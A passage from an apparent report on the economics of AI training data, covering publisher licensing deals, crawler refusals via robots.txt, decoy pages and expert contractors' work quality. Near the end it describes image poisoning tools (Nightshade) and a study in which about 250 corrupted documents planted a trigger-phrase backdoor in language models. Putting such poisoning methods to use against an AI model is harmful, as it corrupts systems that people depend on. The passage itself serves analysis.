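| News Corp–OpenAI (2024) | Over $250 million, partly in credits | 5 years | Unclear | Display, and improving OpenAI's products | Books and other non-news businesses |
| News Corp–Meta (2026) | Up to $50 million a year | At least 3 years | No | Archives for training, current news for products | Content from outside the US and UK |
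| Reddit–Google (2024) | About $60 million a year | Not in the surveys | No | Search and training | Nothing reported |
| New York Times–Amazon (2025) | $20–25 million a year | Not in the surveys | Not reported | Training, summaries and short excerpts | Wirecutter, its product-review site |
| HarperCollins–Microsoft (2024) | $5,000 a book, half to the author | Not in the surveys | No | Training, with limits on word-for-word output | Fiction |

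Some of these terms are uncertain. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) says the company may display News Corp's articles and use them to "enhance its products", a phrase broad enough to cover training. The $250 million figure comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns and which said only that the value "could be" close to that, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI partners with Wall Street Journal publisher News Corp*. News Corp takes part of the payment as credits for OpenAI's services, which are worth less than cash unless it would have bought them anyway.

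Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list this deal as exclusive and suggest that exclusivity raised the price. Yet News Corp later licensed its American and British content to Meta for up to $50 million a year, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp*. That is about the same annual rate as OpenAI's. Unless the exclusivity had expired or covered only certain uses, News Corp had kept the right to sell the same articles again, and OpenAI paid no obvious premium.

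Licensing is very profitable for the seller. Rob Kelly, a former licensing executive who tracks AI deals, says in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that $50 million a year of nearly pure profit could exceed what most of News Corp's publications earn. The money is nearly pure profit only if News Corp doesn't lose readers because of the deal. A publisher that expects to lose those readers to chatbots anyway has little reason to refuse.

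### New deals and settlements in 2026

Kelly's log lists 99 deals, and the deals are increasingly for content that a model looks up while answering a question. By his count, the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, whereas training is now the main emphasis in 40 to 50 percent of deals. A deal can include training without emphasising it, so the decline may be smaller than it sounds.

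Publishers have a good reason to prefer licensing their content for use in AI answers rather than for training. A lab that has trained on an archive keeps most of the benefit when the licence ends, but a lab that shows current news needs a continuing supply, which the publisher can cut off if it dislikes the next offer. Some publishers may therefore be withholding training rights, or labs may not be paying much for them. Google at least seems to want them, as it was reportedly seeking broader permissions from publishers in June, including the right to train on their work (MediaPost, *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals*, 2026).

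Some new deals tie payment to use. Reach, which publishes the *Mirror* and the *Express*, signed one with Amazon (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*). Yahoo joined a collective licence that pays publishers according to how much of their content an AI product uses and whether it credits them (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of "Spotify-like" collective AI content licensing model*). Yelp's deal with OpenAI puts a button in ChatGPT's answers that lets users request a quote from, say, a plumber. This addresses the fear of competition directly, because the chatbot sends customers to Yelp as well as taking them away.

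*Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) links Anthropic's November deal with the Associated Press (AP) to election night, which suggests that Anthropic wanted live results more than old articles.

Other deals ended lawsuits. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* settled its case against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement, Tobitt reports. *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) reports that Suno, which makes an AI music generator, now trains on music licensed from Warner after a settlement. The price of such a deal includes what the AI company would pay to end the lawsuit, so it is a poor guide to the value of the data.

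The largest settlement works out to about $3,100 per book. On 20 July 2026, a federal judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment for using pirated copies of more than 482,000 books. Authors and publishers had claimed about 91 percent of the books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The first instalment, expected in late November, would be about 70 percent of each award, according to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

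The same number of books would have cost $2.4 billion at Microsoft's rate of $5,000 a book. That difference doesn't show that piracy is cheaper than a licence. An earlier judge in the case had found that training on copyrighted books was legal but acquiring them from pirate sites was not, so the $3,100 compensates for the piracy rather than the training. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that the settlement also requires Anthropic to delete the data. A lab buying nearly half a million licences at once could probably have negotiated a discount. Some authors told Veltman (2026), in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, that the payout was small next to the continuing threat from AI.

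The law may be moving in the sellers' favour. In September, a US appeals court upheld a ruling against an AI company that had copied Thomson Reuters' material to build its training data, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). The court rejected the company's defence of fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. If other courts agree, training without a licence will be riskier for labs, and publishers will be able to charge more for the same archives.

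### Why a seller might offer a worse version

A seller can profit from offering an incomplete dataset even if it doesn't fear competition. Suppose a large lab would pay $50 million for a publisher's full archive, or $15 million for a version without the last ten years. A small lab would pay $20 million for the full archive or $12 million for the shorter one. If the publisher sells only the full archive, at one price, it does best by charging $50 million and selling to the large lab alone. At $20 million, both labs would buy, but the publisher would earn only $40 million.

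Now suppose the publisher offers both versions, at $12 million for the shorter one and just under $47 million for the full one. The large lab gains $3 million from the shorter version and slightly more from the full one, so it buys the full one. The small lab buys the shorter one, and the publisher earns almost $59 million in total. It could give the small lab the missing ten years at no extra cost, but then the large lab would want the $12 million deal too.

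*The Design and Price of Information* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2018) develops a theory of this kind of pricing. Buyers need information to make a decision, and the seller can't tell how much each one already knows. The seller does best by offering complete information at a high price and, in many cases, a less accurate version at a lower one. The seller should always offer the complete version, because some buyer will pay more for it than for any other version. The theory therefore can't explain why a supplier would refuse to sell part of an archive to any lab at any price.

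A seller can also split up data of uniform quality. *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* (Ray Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a table with a million rows. The seller charges $5 per million rows for the first 400,000 and $8 per million for the rest, so the first part costs $2 and the whole table $6.80. A buyer with little money can buy just the first part. When several sellers compete, stable prices may not exist, because one seller can always gain by undercutting a rival or raising its own price, but prices settled every time in simulations with real news headlines.

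A publisher that knew what each lab would pay wouldn't need to sell different versions of its archive. It could sell the full archive to the large lab for $50 million and to the small lab for $20 million, in separate secret contracts. Versions are useful when the publisher must post its prices, or when the labs know much better than the publisher what the archive is worth to them.

The publisher also has a reason to split its archive if it fears competition. It should leave out its investigations if selling them would lose it more subscription revenue than a lab would pay. It might instead sell them a year late, when few people would still subscribe to read them.

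### Why silence may not give bad data away

A buyer often can't see how good a dataset is, but the seller may be able to prove it. Two economists argued separately in 1981 that sellers in this position will reveal the quality of their goods, because buyers will assume the worst about anyone who stays silent (Grossman, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*; Milgrom, *Good News and Bad News*).

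Suppose four publishers have archives worth $100,000, $60,000, $40,000 and $20,000 to a lab. The lab knows these four values but not which archive is which, and each publisher can prove its archive's value for free. If all four stay silent, the lab will pay each the average, $55,000. The owner of the best archive can get more by proving its value. The average of the remaining three is then $40,000, so the owner of the $60,000 archive proves its value too. That leaves an average of $30,000, and the owner of the $40,000 archive does the same. The lab then knows that the one silent publisher has the worst archive. On this argument, labs needn't worry much about sellers who hide poor quality.

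The argument is much weaker for training data. Proving the data's value is risky, because a lab that inspects the data closely can copy it. An owner may also have no proof to offer, because she doesn't know how much her data would improve a model. The lab therefore has less reason to treat silence as a sign of low value. Suppose there are many publishers, equally divided among the same four values, and half of them, chosen at random, can't prove anything. The lab will pay about $47,000 for an archive whose owner stays silent. Owners who can prove a value of $100,000 or $60,000 will do so, but those with archives worth $40,000 or $20,000 will get more by staying silent, because the lab can't distinguish them from publishers who have no proof.

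The argument also assumes that the buyer knows what the seller could reveal. OpenAI knew that News Corp owned a book publisher, so it could ask about the books. A lab buying an insurer's claims files may not know that the insurer keeps separate notes on disputed claims, in which case it could infer nothing from the insurer's silence about them.

Grossman's paper also covers warranties, which are often more practical for data. A seller who promises a refund for bad goods doesn't need to prove their quality in advance. Payment by use has a similar effect. Reach earns more from Amazon if Amazon's products use its articles more, so it would lose money by supplying bad ones. Payment by use works for articles that an AI product looks up, but it is much harder to measure how much one article contributed to a model's training.

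### What the terms reveal about motives

A licence may leave material out for at least three reasons. The seller may be keeping it for its own advantage, the seller may not have clear rights to sell it, or the lab may not want it. News Corp and the New York Times each left something out of their deals, and in both cases it is hard to tell why.

News Corp's deal with OpenAI excluded HarperCollins, its book publisher, probably because books required separate terms for their authors, while News Corp could license its newspapers' articles in one contract. A strategic decision to keep valuable books from a competitor is less likely, because News Corp was clearly willing to sell books for AI training. About six months later, HarperCollins licensed books to Microsoft at a price per title and gave half the money to the authors. OpenAI may also have preferred not to pay that much per book.

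Wirecutter is more likely to have been left out strategically. The New York Times included its recipes and its sports site in the Amazon deal, so it was willing to license more than news. Unclear rights probably don't explain why it left out its own product reviews, which Amazon would presumably find useful. Wirecutter earns commissions when readers follow its links and buy something, and it would lose them if Alexa read out its recommendations. However, Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) reports that a spokesperson, asked about the omission, said Amazon and Wirecutter already had "a longstanding relationship". An existing contract may have covered the reviews, or made both companies reluctant to disturb it. If the Times later licensed Wirecutter to a lab that doesn't run a shop, that would suggest the relationship with Amazon was the reason.

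A short contract is just as ambiguous. The AP signed with OpenAI for two years in 2023, before courts had decided whether labs needed licences at all. The AP may have wanted a short term because it expected prices to rise, or OpenAI may have been unwilling to commit for longer. If OpenAI could keep using models trained on AP articles after the contract ended, which is unclear, the short term limited only its access to new articles.

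Some terms would make the motive clearer, if they were public:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The seller's own advantage | The seller offers the missing part at a higher price, or only to buyers who agree not to compete with it |
| Unclear rights | The seller won't guarantee that it owns the missing part, or sells it once the creators agree |
| The lab's lack of interest | The lab had an option to buy the missing part and didn't use it, or other labs turned it down too |

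Microsoft's deal with HarperCollins restricts word-for-word output, which suggests that the publisher worried about people reading its books through a chatbot instead of buying them. HarperCollins still agreed to let Microsoft train on the books, so it seems to have seen copying as a bigger threat than general competition from the model.

A signed licence doesn't prove that the seller had clear rights. The American Federation of Musicians has sued Universal and Warner for licensing recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians, according to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*. If the union wins, other record companies may hold back recordings until they agree terms with the performers, and an outsider could mistake this for a bargaining tactic.

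Secrecy makes these deals harder to judge. News Corp and Meta confirmed their agreement but wouldn't discuss its terms (TheWrap, *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal*). Condé Nast's deal with Meta became public in November 2026 because a former chief executive mentioned it (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). The best-known deals may also be unusual. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, told AdNews that publishers treat them as a baseline even though they are outliers (*AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry*, 2026).

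Refusals are even harder to study than secret deals because a company that turns every lab away has no contract to disclose. A publisher's refusal may be visible if its website blocks AI crawlers, which publishers sometimes do to push labs to pay. But an insurer that keeps its files on its own computers can refuse a lab without anyone outside the negotiation knowing about the request.

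## What websites have closed to AI crawlers, and what models lose

A website owner can refuse AI labs' crawlers without negotiating with the labs, and outsiders can often see the refusal. Few ordinary sites refuse, but most reputable news sites do. In the most direct experiment so far, small models lost almost no general knowledge when their makers respected these refusals, though they may have lost a little medical knowledge. How much a frontier model would lose is much less certain.

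### Requests and barriers

Most websites keep a small public file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that each crawler may copy. An owner can refuse GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, by adding one line that names it and another that puts the whole site off limits. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the internet standard for these files, which says that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", so a crawler that ignores the file can still copy the pages.

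The large AI companies now run separate crawlers for different jobs. OpenAI's GPTBot collects training data, OAI-SearchBot builds the index behind ChatGPT's search answers, and ChatGPT-User fetches a page when a user asks about it. A website owner can therefore refuse to have pages used for training and still appear in search answers. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, added another option in 2025 with Content Signals, a line in robots.txt where owners can set separate permissions for search, AI answers and training.

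The owner of a work may not control the robots.txt file of the site that hosts it. For example, a photographer can't edit that file on someone else's site that hosts her pictures. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) points out this problem and adds that a page redirect can erase a preference the owner had stated.

In the European Union, a website's request that AI crawlers stay away carries legal weight. Copyright law there lets anyone copy lawfully accessible material for data mining unless the rightholder has opted out "by machine-readable means", and the AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to respect such opt-outs.

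Website owners can also block crawlers rather than just ask them to stay away. A server can turn away any visitor that identifies itself as an AI crawler, and a login or paywall keeps out everyone without an account. Sites can also ask visitors to solve puzzles to prove they are human, but these annoy real readers, and AI now solves them easily. A site can block a crawler's internet address, but the operator can switch to another one.

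### Who refuses

The usual baseline is *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), which audited 14,000 web domains behind three public collections of training text (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma). It counted a site as closed if its robots.txt completely refused at least one crawler from a group of AI companies and web archives. Closed sites accounted for about 1 percent of the text in mid-2023 and 5 to 7 percent by April 2024, when they also accounted for 20 to 33 percent of the text from the largest sources. Among the largest news sources, the share rose from 3 percent to nearly 45 percent in a year. OpenAI faced the most refusals. Sites that refused it supplied 25.9 percent of the text from C4's largest sources, compared with 13.3 percent for Anthropic and 4.1 percent for Meta.

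The rise has continued since then, but more slowly. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, tracked reputable news sites through archived copies of their files. The share refusing at least one AI crawler jumped from 23 percent in September 2023 to 50 percent in January 2024, then took until May 2025 to reach nearly 60 percent. By January 2025, refusing sites supplied about 8 percent of FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web text, according to Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*

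The newest figures are from October 2026. That month, Lawenda (2026) checked more than 3.4 million sites in Germany, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia for *Who sets the consent signal?*, and Mehri and colleagues, who run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, checked the sites of 569 startups.

| Sites | Date | Share refusing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputable news sites | May 2025 | 60.0% | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
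| Misinformation sites | May 2025 | 9.1% | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
| German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular | October 2026 | 31.3% | Lawenda |
| All German sites checked | October 2026 | 0.7% | Lawenda |
| All Czech sites checked | October 2026 | 3.8% | Lawenda |
| Business software and finance startups | October 2026 | 3.2% | Mehri and colleagues |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The news figures cover only sites with a robots.txt file and count a site if it refuses any of 63 AI crawlers, while the startup figure counts only refusals of training crawlers. But the differences are too large for these definitions to explain. In all five countries, sites on a list of the world's most popular were 3.6 to 13 times as likely to refuse as other sites. Startups mostly want AI tools to find them, and 82 percent of their robots.txt files didn't mention an AI crawler.

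Many small sites refuse AI training only because a company made the choice for them. Around August 2026, Shoptet, which runs online shops, added a line to its shops' files that permits search but refuses AI training unless the shopkeeper changes it. That line accounts for 78 percent of the refusals among the Czech sites. Without it, the Czech rate would fall from 3.8 to 0.8 percent, close to Germany's. Lawenda found that when vendors switch on refusal by default, 60 to 95 percent of their sites refuse, compared with at most 2.1 percent when owners must switch it on themselves. Shopkeepers who never chose the setting aren't bargaining, so a high refusal rate can be poor evidence that suppliers are holding back data for their own advantage.

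The true rates are probably somewhat higher. Lawenda took most of the site addresses from Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive that many labs use for training, and sites that refuse its crawler rarely appear in it. A random sample of Slovak domains had a refusal rate of 4.3 percent, compared with 2.9 percent on the Common Crawl list.

Websites also restrict crawling or AI use in their terms of service, which often conflict with their robots.txt files. Longpre and colleagues found that 45 percent of C4's text came from sites with such terms, about nine times the share restricted by robots.txt. Crawlers don't process these terms, so the restrictions matter mainly if a site's owner sues.

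### Which crawlers obey

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether crawlers obeyed the robots.txt file on one of their university's websites. They posted increasingly strict versions of the file for two weeks each, ending with one that banned most crawlers from the entire site. The table shows the share of each crawler's requests that complied with the total ban.

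| Crawler | Company | Requests that complied |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 3% |

Apple's and ByteDance's crawlers complied with robots.txt about equally poorly, although only Apple had promised to respect it. Some of the requests that violated the file may have come from other programs, since any program can identify itself as Applebot. Even the crawlers that generally complied had lapses. When an earlier version of the file left one section of the site open, only 30 percent of GPTBot's requests stayed within that section.

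The crawlers that matter most to the leading American labs' training therefore seem to accept a clear refusal, but some of the fetchers that retrieve pages for an assistant's users do not check for one. Between September and November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues asked AI services questions about pages on their own servers and monitored the requests (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026). Anthropic's fetcher checked robots.txt first, but OpenAI's and xAI's never did. OpenAI says the rules "may not apply" when a person starts the fetch. Its fetcher had complied with Kim and colleagues' total ban in early 2025, so OpenAI seems to have changed its practice. xAI's fetcher also presents itself as an ordinary browser, which makes it hard to block. The test pages allowed every crawler, so the study did not test whether fetchers obey a ban, though one that never reads robots.txt could comply only by accident.

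Even if every crawler obeyed a site's refusal, labs could still have its text. They would keep the copies they already have, and they could get more from Common Crawl if the owner refused GPTBot but not Common Crawl's crawler. Lawenda found that, depending on the country, between 47 and 82 percent of sites that refuse AI crawlers by name don't refuse Common Crawl. Other sites also republish the same words. When Fan and colleagues removed every refusing site from FineWeb-Edu, the share of documents containing a 50-word match with the *New York Times* website fell by only a quarter.

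### Licence fees and readers

A publisher that blocks crawlers to win a licence wants labs to go without its archive until they pay. It should block training crawlers, allow those that send it readers, and make an exception for any lab that signs a licence. A publisher trying to protect its readership has more reason to block search crawlers and user fetchers, because an AI answer can replace a visit to its site.

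Few publishers fit neatly into either group. In May 2025, 53 percent of reputable news sites refused GPTBot and 45 percent refused ChatGPT-User, so many were blocking both the training crawler and the fetcher that retrieves current news for users. They may have had both motives, or they may have copied a long list of crawler names without considering each one. Reputable sites' robots.txt files mentioned 15.5 AI crawlers on average. A few sites seem to have acted out of anger. In July 2024, 26 went from partly allowing Perplexity's crawler to banning it, a month after news reports that it was ignoring robots.txt.

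Websites have reason to fear that AI summaries will take their readers. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a successor to robots.txt, cites a Pew Research Center study that followed 900 American adults' browsing in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of Google searches that showed an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of those that didn't, and they clicked a source cited in the summary 1 percent of the time. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference, and people may ask simpler questions in the searches that produce them.

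Blocking may not bring those readers back, though. If one newspaper blocks a chatbot, the chatbot can answer from a rival's report of the same event, and the rival gets any remaining clicks. Robots.txt also does little to stop fetchers that never read it. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reuse one fetched copy to answer other users' questions, so a publisher that charges per fetch gets paid once for several answers.

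Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, tried to measure how blocking AI crawlers affects publishers' traffic. About 75 percent of the top publishers they studied had blocked the crawlers, at different times from mid-2023, so they could compare publishers that had blocked with those that hadn't yet or never did. Weekly visits fell by about 7 percent in the six weeks after blocking. A panel that records only people's browsing showed a drop of similar size, which suggests that the fall wasn't only lost bot traffic, but that estimate is imprecise. Some publishers removed their blocks in 2024.

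A 7 percent loss is surprisingly large and quick. Zhao and Berman acknowledge that chatbots sent publishers few readers before May 2024, when the main analysis ends. They suggest that publishers that blocked crawlers lost visits mainly because chatbots stopped mentioning them. But blocking a crawler doesn't remove a newspaper's articles from a model already trained on them, so chatbots could have stopped mentioning the newspaper within weeks only where they were looking up live pages. Publishers may also have blocked crawlers when they expected to lose readers, in which case some of the fall would have happened anyway. It is safer to conclude that blocking brought no visible gain in readers than that it caused a 7 percent loss.

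Even if blocking crawlers does reduce revenue from site visits, it could pay off by helping a publisher win a licence. Several publishers signed licences after refusing crawlers. Suppose a newspaper earns $60 million a year from visits to its site and blocking would cost it 7 percent of that, or $4.2 million. For a licence worth $20 million a year, blocking is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a deal by more than 21 percentage points. A famous newspaper might expect that, but a local one that no lab has contacted should probably not block crawlers unless it has other reasons to object.

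### Models trained without the refusing sites

Fan and colleagues trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether their training text included sites that had refused AI crawlers by January 2025. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns, and was trained on 100 billion tokens. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on all the sites averaged 42.5 percent, and the one trained without the refusing sites averaged 42.8 percent. A third model, trained without the refusing sites or 1,158 news publishers, averaged 42.6 percent. These differences are too small to be meaningful.

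More specific tests showed some losses. The model trained without the refusing sites was worse at facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and worse at spotting claims doctored to mislead it. Fan and colleagues suspect that scientific and medical sites contribute much of the ability to recall such facts, and that newspapers contribute some of the ability to spot doctored claims. Yet removing all the news publishers didn't lower scores on political facts or on facts that change over time, probably because so many other sites repeat the news.

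To compare subjects, they took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens from sites that allow AI crawlers and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without data from sites in a particular field that block them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Subject | Test | Permitted sites only | With the field's refusing sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Reuters articles | 65.1 | 64.6 |
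| News | Facts that change over time | 52.8 | 54.1 |
| Medicine | Biomedical research | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Medicine | Public health and science claims | 44.5 | 46.9 |
| Science | School and early college science | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Medicine is the only subject with a gain on every test. The gain is modest, given that scores moved by up to about a point even when the added text was unrelated to the test, and a shorter training run showed no clear medical benefit. The refusing medical sites on the list also supplied about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion from news and 1.4 billion from mathematics and science. The result may therefore reflect the amount of text each field withheld as much as the value of that text.

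The experiment probably understates what a frontier lab would lose, partly because both models in each pair were trained on the same amount of text, so the test measured only the effect of changing the mixture. A lab that had already used nearly all the good text on the web would have less to train on. By the standard formula from earlier, with *β* at 0.3, losing 8 percent of the data would add about 2.5 percent to the part of a model's error that more data can reduce, a small increase but one a lab would notice.

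Second, models this small may not store enough knowledge for a loss to show. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from *New York Times* articles. The model trained on the refusing sites got 28.9 percent right and the one trained without them got 27.5 percent, when guessing would score 25. DeepSeek's R1, a far larger model, got 91.7 percent right without seeing the articles. A larger model might lose more, but it may also be better at picking up the same facts from other sites, so this experiment can't show whether the gap grows with size.

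Apertus, a Swiss open model with up to 70 billion parameters, shows that respecting refusals is practical on a much larger scale. Its developers applied refusals retroactively, removing pages that crawlers had collected before the owners objected, and lost more text in English than in other languages, according to *Apertus* (2025). Measuring how the removal affected the model would require training a second version with the removed text included, which is expensive for a model of that size.

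### When a loss would matter

A model loses little when a page is removed from training if other pages contain the same facts. It loses more if the page was the only source, and most if the owner stops writing. A newspaper that blocks crawlers still publishes, so its facts spread to other pages and a lab can later buy a licence, but a specialist site that shuts down leaves nothing to license.

Sites that barely cover their costs are at the greatest risk of closing. Suppose a forum for repairing old tractors earns $30,000 a year from advertising and costs $28,000 to run. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) cites an estimate that Google's AI summaries cut visits to affected Wikipedia articles by about 15 percent. The same fall would reduce the forum's income to $25,500, and the owner would have to close it, charge for access or run it at a loss. A university or a government agency would carry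 on, because advertising doesn't pay for its work.

A lab should therefore worry most about sites that combine rare knowledge with thin margins. These sites refuse crawlers less often than large publishers with subscribers, which can better afford to refuse and whose news is the easiest to find elsewhere. A count of robots.txt refusals can miss the more serious problem, since the tractor forum may shut down without ever refusing a crawler, and AI-written text couldn't replace what its members knew.

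### Reliable and unreliable news

Unreliable sites are much more open to AI crawlers than reliable ones. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news outlets for accuracy. By May 2025, 60.0 percent of the reputable sites with a robots.txt disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites are more popular on average, but this doesn't fully explain the gap, which appears mainly among sites outside the 10,000 most visited.

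If a lab respected all of these refusals, including those aimed at other companies, it would keep 1,391 of the 3,299 working reputable sites and 627 of the 672 misinformation sites. Misinformation sites would go from 17 to 31 percent of the total. *When Search Eats the Web* describes a similar process in theory, in which the best publishers close first and the remaining text gets worse.

The real effect on models is probably smaller. A lab normally has to respect only refusals aimed at its own crawler, and it can license reputable news and drop sites with poor ratings. Fan and colleagues' small model did no worse on political facts without the news publishers, but it was less resistant to doctored claims, which is a reason for some concern.

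The gap between reputable and misinformation sites also nearly disappears where sites enforce their refusals. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues visited the sites while posing as Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8 percent of the reputable sites and 25.6 percent of the misinformation sites blocked them. Under an older Anthropic crawler name, the figures were 18.0 and 10.2 percent. Many of the misinformation sites may use a security service that rejects bots automatically. A lab that obeys robots.txt will therefore collect a more skewed sample of the news than one that ignores it and collects every page it can access.

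### Decoy pages and altered images

Some site owners give unwanted crawlers bad data instead of turning them away. This differs from shading because there is no agreement between the owner and the crawler's operator to break. Kim and colleagues mention the tarpit, a program that generates endless fake pages to trap a crawler. Cloudflare launched a milder version called AI Labyrinth in 2025, which leads misbehaving crawlers through AI-written pages about real science unrelated to the site. The links to these pages also help Cloudflare identify bots, since a human reader would have no reason to follow them.

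Decoys probably waste crawlers' time more than they damage models. C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma were all filtered to remove duplicate and low-quality pages, and nonsense is easy to catch. Fluent decoys are harder to recognise, but a crawler can limit how many pages it takes from one site. If the decoys are accurate, as Cloudflare intends, training on them does a model little harm.

Artists have more precise tools in Glaze and Nightshade, programs from University of Chicago researchers that change a picture in ways people barely notice. Glaze is meant to stop a model from learning an artist's style, and Nightshade is meant to make it learn the wrong thing about what the picture shows. Artists have downloaded them millions of times. In the Chicago team's tests, about a hundred pictures of one subject altered with Nightshade could make a leading image model of the time draw that subject wrongly.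 The team controlled the training in those tests, so the results don't show that Nightshade has harmed a commercial model.

Labs can respond by detecting and cleaning pictures altered with Nightshade. In 2025 another group of researchers presented LightShed, which recognised nearly all Nightshade images in its tests and could remove much of the protection. Labs have the advantage over time because they can clean their collections whenever a better filter appears, while an artist can't update a picture that a lab has already copied. Still, an artist may be satisfied if her pictures become enough of a nuisance that labs skip them.

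In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 corrupted documents in the training data could give a language model one narrow flaw. The number needed was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models had been trained on far more clean text. So while one honest supplier among millions hardly matters, data designed to cause a particular fault may keep its effect as the training set grows.

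The flaw in that experiment was deliberately harmless. The models produced gibberish after a certain phrase but otherwise worked normally. A few hundred bad pages wouldn't make a model worse at law or medicine in general, so they give a publisher little leverage over price. But a lab that can't be sure its filters catch corrupted pages should be willing to pay somewhat more for an archive from a publisher it can identify and hold to a contract.

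## Bad data from expert contractors: deliberate or careless?

Some experts hand in bad work despite signing contracts with the data vendors that hire them. Most of the known failures look like the result of haste, cheating for money or poor instructions. No public evidence shows experts doing poor work because they fear that AI will replace them. But an expert with that fear could leave out a useful insight, which is the kind of deliberate underperformance that vendors' checks are least likely to catch.

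### One task from order to delivery

Suppose a lab finds that its model is bad at reviewing commercial leases, so it orders 1,000 tasks from a vendor. Each task is a hard question about a lease, with a rubric for grading the answer. The lab pays $600 for every task it accepts. The vendor pays a lawyer $100 an hour to write each task, with a target of three hours, and pays a second lawyer $90 to review it. That leaves the vendor $210, or 35 percent, which is in line with the reported split at Mercor.

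| Party | Earns money from | Can see | Can't easily see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Selling the finished model | Whether a whole batch improves the model | Which lawyer's work helped |
| Vendor | Tasks the lab accepts | Hours, screens and results of checks | Whether the tasks improve the model |
| Writer | Hours, up to the target | How hard she tried and what she left out | What the lab wants the task for |
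| Reviewer | Hours or tasks reviewed | The finished rubric | How the writer produced it |

Experts' work goes through several checks before the buyer accepts it. *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* lists automated tests, gold tasks (which have known answers), peer review, a senior expert to settle disputes, rework, and the buyer's own acceptance test. Accounts of data that hackers stole from Mercor in March 2026 describe a similar system, in which an AI model graded the work first, a lead reviewer took the doubtful cases, and other reviewers independently regraded some of the work. These checks give the vendor many chances to catch mistakes, but only the writer knows how good a rubric she could have written.

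The lab then trains on the batch and often changes its order based on the results. Suppose a careful lawyer needs five hours per task under the new instructions. If the vendor pays for all five, its share falls from $210 to $10. It can ask the lab for more money, or keep the three-hour target and hope the lawyers work faster. Nearly all the Mercor contractors who spoke to the reporter who followed Katya said that demands rose while time limits and pay fell as projects went on. On her third project, Katya had to write the rubrics and also find questions that the model got wrong, in the same time as before and for $8 an hour less.

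### Why careful work may not pay

A fixed fee per task rewards speed. If the lawyer got $300 per task, she would make $100 an hour by doing the work herself in three hours, or $300 an hour by having a chatbot do most of it and finishing in one hour. Bisma Farooq, an Indian journalist interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, labelled data for a fixed fee per task and found competing for assignments exhausting.

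Hourly pay removes the temptation to rush but rewards slow work, so vendors add target times and tracking software. A strict target brings the temptation back. A lawyer paid $100 an hour who needs five hours for a task but can bill only three earns $60 an hour if she does it properly. One Mercor contractor, a television producer, switched off the tracker while he read instructions and worked unpaid when he ran over, but only because he was afraid of losing the work.

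Many lower-paid workers say they lack the time or training to do the job well. In the union survey mentioned earlier, AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, more than half of the workers given time estimates for tasks said the estimates were often too short for accurate work. In the same survey, 87 percent said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The median wage in the survey was $15 an hour, so these figures may not hold for lawyers earning $100 an hour.

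Sudden cancellations also give contractors less reason to be careful, because they make future work worth less. Suppose a lawyer earns $1,000 a week, and rushing a task saves her $300 worth of time but carries a 10 percent chance of losing the project. If she expects ten more weeks of work, rushing loses her $1,000 on average, which is more than it saves. If she expects only two more weeks, the average loss is $200, so she gains by rushing. Unexplained dismissals have a similar effect, because workers can't tell whether being careful would have saved their jobs. *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours* (Bitter, 2026) describes chaotic scheduling and unexplained dismissals among contractors whom Uber hired to train AI, even though Uber paid better than their previous AI training jobs.

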